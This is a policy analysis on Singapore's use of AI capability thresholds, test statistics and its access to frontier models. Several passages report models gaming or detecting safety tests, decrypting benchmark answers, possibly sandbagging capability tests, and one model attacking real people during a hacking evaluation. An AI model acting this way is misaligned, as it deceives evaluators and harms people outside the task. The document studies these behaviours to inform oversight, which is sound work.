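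A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being benchmarked can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and this comparison used one environment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Even so, a regulator with a 20% threshold for cheating would have reached opposite conclusions about Fable 5.2 depending on whether the prompt mentioned the benchmark.

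Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, which went in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. This may explain why Fable 5.2 cheated less, because the added line revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

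Awareness of being tested can also inflate a model's capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, and decrypted its answers. An inflated score can cause a false alarm about a capability threshold, although the ability to identify a test and decrypt its answers is itself worrying.

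The problem extends beyond American models. In June, Neo Research, a safety-testing lab in Singapore, published results for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores of 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Singapore therefore cannot avoid the problem by concentrating on open models, which its own institute can test without asking a developer for access.

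Most of this research studies how models behave, whereas capability thresholds depend on what models can do. A model could mislead a test of hacking skill only by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Bengio and colleagues want tests that still work when a model may be doing this. But evidence that a model often suspects its behaviour is being tested does not show that it hides its abilities, so regulators should not discount all capability tests because of the 96% figure.

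A bad result also deserves more weight than a good one. During a UK AISI test of hacking ability in July, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In reruns, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that evaluators should treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. A threshold can follow the same logic, so that a failure triggers the safeguards but a pass does not automatically clear a model that suspected it was being tested.

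### Seven tasks out of 50

Suppose a rule requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 20% of a certain type of hacking task. A developer tests its model on 50 such tasks. The model solves seven, or 14%, and the developer announces that the model is below the threshold.

The 50 tasks are only a sample of those the developer could have set, so the model's true success rate may be higher or lower than 14%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a plausible range. If p is the share of tasks solved, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are

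(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.14 and n = 50, this comes to (0.178 ± 0.104) / 1.077, or about 7% to 26%, so the developer cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would solve seven or fewer of the 50 tasks about 19% of the time.

More tasks would narrow the interval. The table assumes that the model keeps solving 14% of them.

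| Tasks | Solved | 95% interval | Does it exclude 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 7.0–26.2% | No |
| 100 | 14 | 8.5–22.1% | No |
| 200 | 28 | 9.9–19.5% | Yes, just |
| 500 | 70 | 11.2–17.3% | Yes |

The developer would need about 170 tasks to rule out 20%. Good tasks are scarce. The network's testers had to adapt many of theirs from chatbot tests, and experts may need days to write and check a hard hacking task.

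A safety margin is the quicker solution. If the level of concern is a 20% success rate, the rule could require safeguards once a model solves five of 50 tasks, or 10%. A model with a true rate of 20% would then miss the threshold only about 2% of the time, compared with 44% if the threshold were ten tasks. The drawback is false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 10% would trigger the safeguards 57% of the time.

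Better tests reduce these false alarms, as the Consensus argues. With 200 tasks, the rule could apply once a model solves 29, or 14.5%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would still fall below that threshold only about 2% of the time, but one with a true rate of 10% would trigger a false alarm about 3% of the time instead of 57%.

The third option is to assign the burden of proof. If the developer must show that its model is below 20%, the whole interval has to lie below that figure, so the model can solve at most four of the 50 tasks. If the government must show that the model is above 20%, the model has to solve at least 16. Any result from five to 15 goes against whoever has the burden of proof, so the model that solved seven needs stronger safeguards only if the burden is on the developer.

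Who bears the burden of proof also affects how good the tests will be. A developer that has to prove its model safe needs more than ten tasks, because even if the model failed all ten, the confidence interval for its success rate would reach 28%. The developer therefore has a reason to pay for 200. If the government has to prove the model dangerous, a small, inconclusive test serves the developer better. OpenAI applied something like the stricter standard to itself in August, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

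The case for waiting is stronger when no affordable test could clear a model, because putting the burden of proof on the developer would then amount to a ban. One compromise is to make the response depend on how clear the result is. If the model solved five to 15 tasks, the developer would have to test it on more tasks before release, and if it solved 16 or more, the developer would have to add the full safeguards. Extra testing costs much less than a long delay, so a weak test can more easily justify it.

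This arithmetic doesn't help if the tasks are the wrong ones or the model deliberately underperforms. A model that can solve 21% of the tasks but deliberately fails a third of those will score 14%, and with 500 tasks the developer will be very confident in an estimate that is too low. To check for this, testers can train a copy of the model to do well on similar tasks and see whether its score rises sharply. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, so 50 variations on ten problems would give a much less certain result than 50 separate problems.

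Poor precision matters most near the threshold. Kestrel, the invented model in the earlier example, broke into 22 of 40 systems. Its interval runs from about 40% to 69%, so even this small test would put it well above a threshold of 20%. Some real changes have also been large enough to notice without a 500-task test. Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of real-world flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

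### Results that would favour each side

Future tests could make either position much stronger. The figures here are invented and refer to the model that solved 14% of its tasks.

| Question | Would favour waiting | Would favour cautious thresholds now |
|---|---|---|
| Do different testers agree? | Two institutes test the model and get 6% and 35% | They get 12% and 17% |
| Does the score reflect real danger? | People with high-scoring models do no better in realistic trials than people with low-scoring ones | They do steadily better as the score rises |
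| Do models hold back? | Training a copy raises the score by 2 points for one model and 40 for the next | It raises the score by about 5 points for every model |
| How common are false alarms? | A sensible margin catches nearly every new model, including weak ones | It catches only a few of the most capable models |

Holding back is the hardest of these to interpret. Supporters of thresholds could use a larger margin to account for a large hidden ability, which works if the hidden part is about the same size in every model. But if it varies unpredictably, a margin wide enough for the worst case would catch almost every model, and critics who say weak tests cannot support a rule would be right about that test.

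Present evidence suggests that tests of how agents behave are mostly too unreliable to trigger obligations. The AI judges in the network's exercise disagreed with people in at least 15% of cases in every language, and one line in a prompt can change a model's conduct completely. The case for a cautious threshold is stronger for hacking, where grading can be objective and recent gains have been large. Tests for help with biological weapons are in between, because a realistic trial with novices is slow and expensive, but a missed danger could kill far more people.

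The timing of a test also affects what it can catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Even a threshold with an ideal margin would have missed the incident if the developer had checked the threshold only before release.

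Singapore could help fill in the first row of the table by asking several members of the network to run the same hacking tasks on the same model and publish how far their results differ. They would need a version of the model that rarely refuses, and if the model is closed, only its developer can provide one.

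## What Singapore can obtain from frontier AI developers

Testing a closed model's most dangerous abilities requires the developer's help, and the leading frontier developers are all foreign. One view is that Singapore therefore could not enforce its own thresholds, and does better by offering expertise and a neutral place to meet in return for access and information. The opposing view is that Singapore can make demands because developers want its customers, government contracts and regulators' approval. In 2026 the government twice had to address frontier models that Singapore could not access or might lose access to.

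### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across all major operating systems and web browsers. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the company gave the model only to a limited group of firms.

Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How answered questions about Mythos from four members of Parliament on 5 May. Tan said the government had no access to the model and knew of no local bank that did (MDDI, 2026). "Without direct access, we cannot test the model ourselves," he said. Officials instead relied on published evaluations, intelligence about attacks, and talks with AI developers and with partners who had access.

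Tan also played down the importance of this model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable hacking skills and was more widely available, and open models would probably catch up within months. That is a good reason to strengthen defences against all these models. It also means Singapore could have learned something by testing GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's help, but Tan did not mention any such test.

Saktiandi Supaat asked which early-warning "indicators or triggers" the government was developing. Tan described three sources of warning: talks with technology companies about new capabilities, the Cyber Security Agency's monitoring of attacks, and searches for weak points in Singapore's own systems. Only the talks are likely to reveal a new capability before an attacker uses it, and they depend on what the companies choose to share. A trigger also needs a threshold and a response, and Tan named neither.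 For example, the government could require hospitals to fix critical flaws within three days once a developer reports that its model can break into well-defended systems unaided.

Yet the government did respond to Mythos. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) called in the chief executives of major financial institutions. On the day of Tan's reply, the Cyber Security Agency wrote to the boards of all owners of critical systems, telling them to review their defences against AI-enabled attacks. The agency was also reviewing the owners' legal obligations, because attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw. A report about one model's capabilities had set off a national response, much as a threshold would, but officials had to work out what to do after the news. The letter went out the month after Anthropic's announcement, and might have gone out the same week if a plan had been ready.

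In August, Lee Hui Ying asked how the government was assessing the risks after OpenAI's models carried out cyberattacks on their own. MDDI (2026) referred Lee to Tan's answer from May, in which Tan said "we have not yet seen" fully autonomous agents running entire attack campaigns. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, came at least close to that. Tan's practical advice, such as fixing flaws faster, was still sound, but the assessment of the danger needed updating.

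### The US order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the United States barred foreign nationals from using two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the order applied to foreigners inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's employees. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

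The government soon eased the order, letting Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic said access would return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

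Kenneth Tiong asked the Singapore government how it would secure access against further American restrictions, and how far behind the frontier it was willing to fall. The ministry answered on 7 July, almost a week after the models became available again. MDDI (2026) did not mention their return, and its answer did not depend on it. It said that frontier models were helpful for advanced research and cybersecurity but made up a small part of demand. It also said that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access, so Singapore should be "realistic", make the most of the models it could get, and work with several providers. The ministry did not say how far behind the frontier it was willing to fall.

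Using several providers is sensible for a company that needs a working product. If the bank from the earlier examples had built its refund agent on Fable 5, the agent would have stopped working in June unless the bank had another model ready. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might face similar problems with future frontier models that raise national security concerns.

A second provider does not help Singapore learn what the first provider's model can do. Seeking more providers may even make thresholds harder to introduce, because a government that wants as many as possible has a reason not to impose conditions on any of them.

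The episode also showed that Anthropic treats governments differently. After the order, Bove reports, it promised to give American federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could look for weaknesses. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common score for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. That would be a kind of if-then rule, triggered by safeguard failures rather than capabilities. Anthropic hoped it might become a template for other countries, but the first version would come from American companies working with their own government.

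Britain has obtained more than Singapore without any power to stop a release. Anthropic said that Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5, according to VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5*. The same institute later examined a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. This is the best evidence that expertise can get a government early access, but Singapore could not count on the same result, because Britain is a much larger country and Google DeepMind is based there. Helping to test a model also gives a government information about it without guaranteeing that it will stay available, as British users found when they lost Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

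### The agreement with Microsoft

IMDA and Microsoft signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 12 June, the same day as the American order. TechNode Global lists its three areas:

- joint research, including on AI agents and on ways to test models in several languages
- sharing information on AI safety and security
- developing a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models

The third area matters most for thresholds. IMDA, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Microsoft will "explore" how governments and infrastructure operators could get access to frontier models for purposes such as safety testing. They will write a white paper on what those users need and what model providers have to consider. The agreement is about how access might work, and neither side announced that Singapore would receive a model before release or results from tests of dangerous capabilities.

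Commenting on Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, IMDA told Lee that earlier access would let trusted partners "strengthen defences against AI-enabled exploitation". But a memorandum of understanding is usually a statement of intent that neither party can enforce in court. The announced terms include no deadline for granting access and no penalty for refusing it.

Microsoft is also an odd partner for this purpose, because it is not a leading frontier developer like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. IMDA explained the choice by saying that Microsoft has its own language model and offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service. That makes Microsoft useful for learning how access works in practice. But it probably could not give IMDA a version of an OpenAI model that rarely refuses requests unless OpenAI agreed.

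Microsoft has similar agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft also plans to work with other countries' institutes through the international testing network, to which Singapore belongs. Singapore could therefore still gain early access through this relationship. A white paper setting out who may see what, and under which security rules, would be a reasonable first step.

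Singapore's deals with other developers are mostly about using AI. Google signed a memorandum with MDDI on 20 May to deploy frontier AI at scale, according to W.Media's *Google and Singapore ink MOU to deploy frontier AI at scale* (2026). Digital Watch's *Singapore and Google expand partnership on frontier AI deployment* adds that Google is working with IMDA on multilingual safety benchmarks, and that Google and Singaporean agencies are testing how computer-using agents behave in realistic settings. These tests don't cover dangerous capabilities.

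OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA also agreed in May to collaborate with Singapore. IMDA's *Singapore deepens AI ecosystem with global collaborators to accelerate real-world deployment* (2026) presents the collaborations as ways to bring AI into key industries. None of these deals is known to give Singapore early access to a model.

### The October requests and the resilience taskforce

Chee reports that on 2 October Minister Teo called developers' existing safeguards insufficient and said Singapore had to work with developers, researchers and outside testers to understand advanced models. The two statements are consistent if Singapore wants developers' information mainly to prepare its own defences.

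K Shanmugam, the coordinating minister for national security, made a more specific request on 13 October, after meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and other companies at a cybersecurity conference in Singapore. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) reports that Singapore and many other countries wanted transparency, so that governments would know in real time exactly what had happened. Shanmugam also asked for early warning when incidents occur. CNA's *Singapore asks major tech firms for full transparency, quicker information-sharing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the companies generally showed "an attitude of cooperation". No company is reported to have made a specific promise.

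The request covers incidents because it was a reaction to OpenAI's late report of the Australian breach. A warning based on a capability threshold would come earlier. If the developer of Kestrel, the invented model from an earlier example, had agreed to report incidents, it would call Singapore after Kestrel had attacked a real hospital. Under an agreement to report threshold findings, it would call on the day of the test result, giving the hospital time to prepare.

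Shanmugam came closer to the reasoning behind thresholds when asked whether governments and the public should have the most advanced AI security tools. The minister compared these tools to powerful weapons and favoured care over who gets them "and under what conditions". Restrictions like these would have to depend on what a tool can do, since harmless tools need none. But Shanmugam did not suggest a level at which restrictions should begin. Singapore would also have to be a trusted user to get the tools.

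The next day, IMDA announced the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, which has more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. According to AsiaOne, they will work on responding faster to AI-assisted attacks, protecting critical systems, and sharing intelligence about new attack methods. They are due to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

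The taskforce is for defenders in the communications and media sector, and its announced tasks do not include setting duties for AI developers. It could still benefit from the developers' findings. Telecommunications companies can prepare better if they know that a new model is good at attacking network equipment than if they know only that AI is improving. If developers keep releasing models at the pace of the past year, several new ones will probably come out before the guidelines.

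### Singapore's bargaining power

Singapore's most obvious source of power is its market, but the country has only about 6 million people, as Teo told a UN panel in February (*Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, 2026). OpenAI has chosen Singapore as its Asia-Pacific base, according to Indiplomacy, so the authorities also have a local office to deal with. California already regulates large developers, so Singapore would not be the first to do so.

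How much market access helps Singapore depends on what it asks for. Suppose a developer sells $200 million of AI services a year in Singapore, and delaying its next model worldwide by three months would cost it $2 billion. Singapore could make one of three demands.

| Demand | Cost of complying | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Do not release the model anywhere until its safeguards are ready | $2 billion | Refuse, and leave Singapore if necessary |
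| Do not release it in Singapore until then | Up to $50 million | Delay it in Singapore only |
| Send Singapore the threshold findings the company already has | Perhaps $1 million | Send them |

The figures are invented, but the costs would probably differ greatly in reality too. The first demand would protect Singapore best, but it is the one the developer would refuse. Singapore could enforce the second, but it would do little good. A criminal abroad could still use the model against a Singaporean hospital, while the hospital could not use it to find flaws in its own systems.

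The third demand is much more promising. Meeting it would take the developer little work and would give Singapore a warning, though it would not make the model any safer. A detailed finding could help attackers if it leaked, so Singapore would have to show that it could keep such findings secret. The American government, which has just treated foreign users as a security risk, might also object to its companies sharing sensitive results.

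Procurement is a second source of leverage. In 2025, HTX, the technology agency that serves Singapore's police and other home affairs services, signed a contract with Mistral AI and Microsoft to develop AI models (Microsoft, 2025). Mistral has not yet delivered the safety framework it promised in Seoul. A government buyer can ask for such a framework as a condition of the contract, without passing a law. This works best with companies that need the contract, and the largest developers can more easily do without it. The models that government agencies buy are also often not the most dangerous ones. For example, Microsoft's part of the HTX project involved adapting a small language model.

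Regulators for particular sectors have more legal power. The Cyber Security Agency can give orders to owners of critical systems, and MAS supervises the banks. If MAS let banks connect a model to their payment systems only after its developer had shared the results of its hacking tests, a developer that wanted the banks' business would get the same request from all its large banking customers at once. MAS has not proposed such a rule. It would also have been little use with Mythos Preview, because no local bank was known to have the model and banks were struggling to obtain it, so MAS could not have put pressure on the developer by threatening to keep it out.

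The argument that Singapore has little power rests on its dependence on foreign technology, which ministers have openly acknowledged. "We are all now dependent on these major tech companies," Shanmugam said in October. Singapore also depends on foreign hardware. CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Teo had to reassure businesses in November about their access to AI infrastructure, after the United States introduced new restrictions and licensing requirements on sales of advanced chips to Singapore. Because Singapore needs American chips and models, it has good reason not to start a dispute with American developers.

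Singapore's other option is to use its expertise and its position between the great powers. It has run joint tests in languages that American developers may neglect, and both American and Chinese companies contributed to the 2026 Consensus. GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* notes that frontier developers attended the meeting behind the Consensus. This was only two weeks after Tan had told Parliament about the lack of access to Mythos. Hosting developers had not yet given Singapore access to their most capable model.

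Singapore's small size would matter less if it acted with other countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the countries that joined Singapore in signing September's declaration on frontier AI want mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. The United States and China did not sign, and The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questions how much the initiative can achieve without them. Those two countries could block a rule on how their companies train models. But a developer would find it harder to refuse information to the European Union and 21 countries together than to Singapore alone, because it could not easily give up all those customers.

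Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested in October that small groups of interested countries from different regions should take the lead on practical tools, as AsiaOne reports. A common form for reporting threshold findings would suit such a group. The signatories could agree on the form without deciding whose thresholds were right, since each developer would report against its own thresholds.

The events of 2026 mostly support doubts that Singapore could enforce limits on frontier models by itself, but they do not show that it must rely on voluntary cooperation. It could probably use its market, contracts and regulators to obtain information that developers already have, especially if other countries ask for the same thing. The government has not tried to make disclosure compulsory, so nobody knows how developers would react.

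### Who receives threshold findings

No announced arrangement gives Singapore a right to learn that a model has reached a developer's threshold.

| Arrangement | What Singapore gets or would get | Threshold findings? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks with developers | Early insights into new capabilities | Possibly, if a developer chooses to share them |
| Memorandum with Microsoft | Research, shared information and a white paper on access | Not promised, though shared information could include them |
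| Memorandum with Google | Tests of agents and multilingual benchmarks | Not announced |
| Shanmugam's request | Immediate information about incidents | Not part of the reported request |
| Wong's reporting pilot | Reports of incidents and near misses | Only if countries include them in the categories they agree on |
| Resilience taskforce | Shared intelligence on methods of attack | Not among its announced tasks |

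Singapore can read what developers publish. For example, officials could learn of OpenAI's concerns about Astra in August, when the public did. They may also have received private warnings, but a developer can stop giving these at any time, and it may publish its findings only when the model is ready for release.

The Microsoft memorandum would be a natural place to start because it already covers information sharing. Microsoft has its own safety framework, so it could promise to tell IMDA within a day or two when one of its models reaches a threshold in that framework. The promise would cover only Microsoft's models, but IMDA could then ask OpenAI and Google for the same.

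Singapore could also decide now how it would respond to such a warning. For example, if any developer reported a model at OpenAI's Critical level or a similar level, the Cyber Security Agency could order owners of critical systems to fix known serious flaws by a set deadline. This if-then commitment would bind hospitals and power companies in Singapore and would not require control over a developer abroad.
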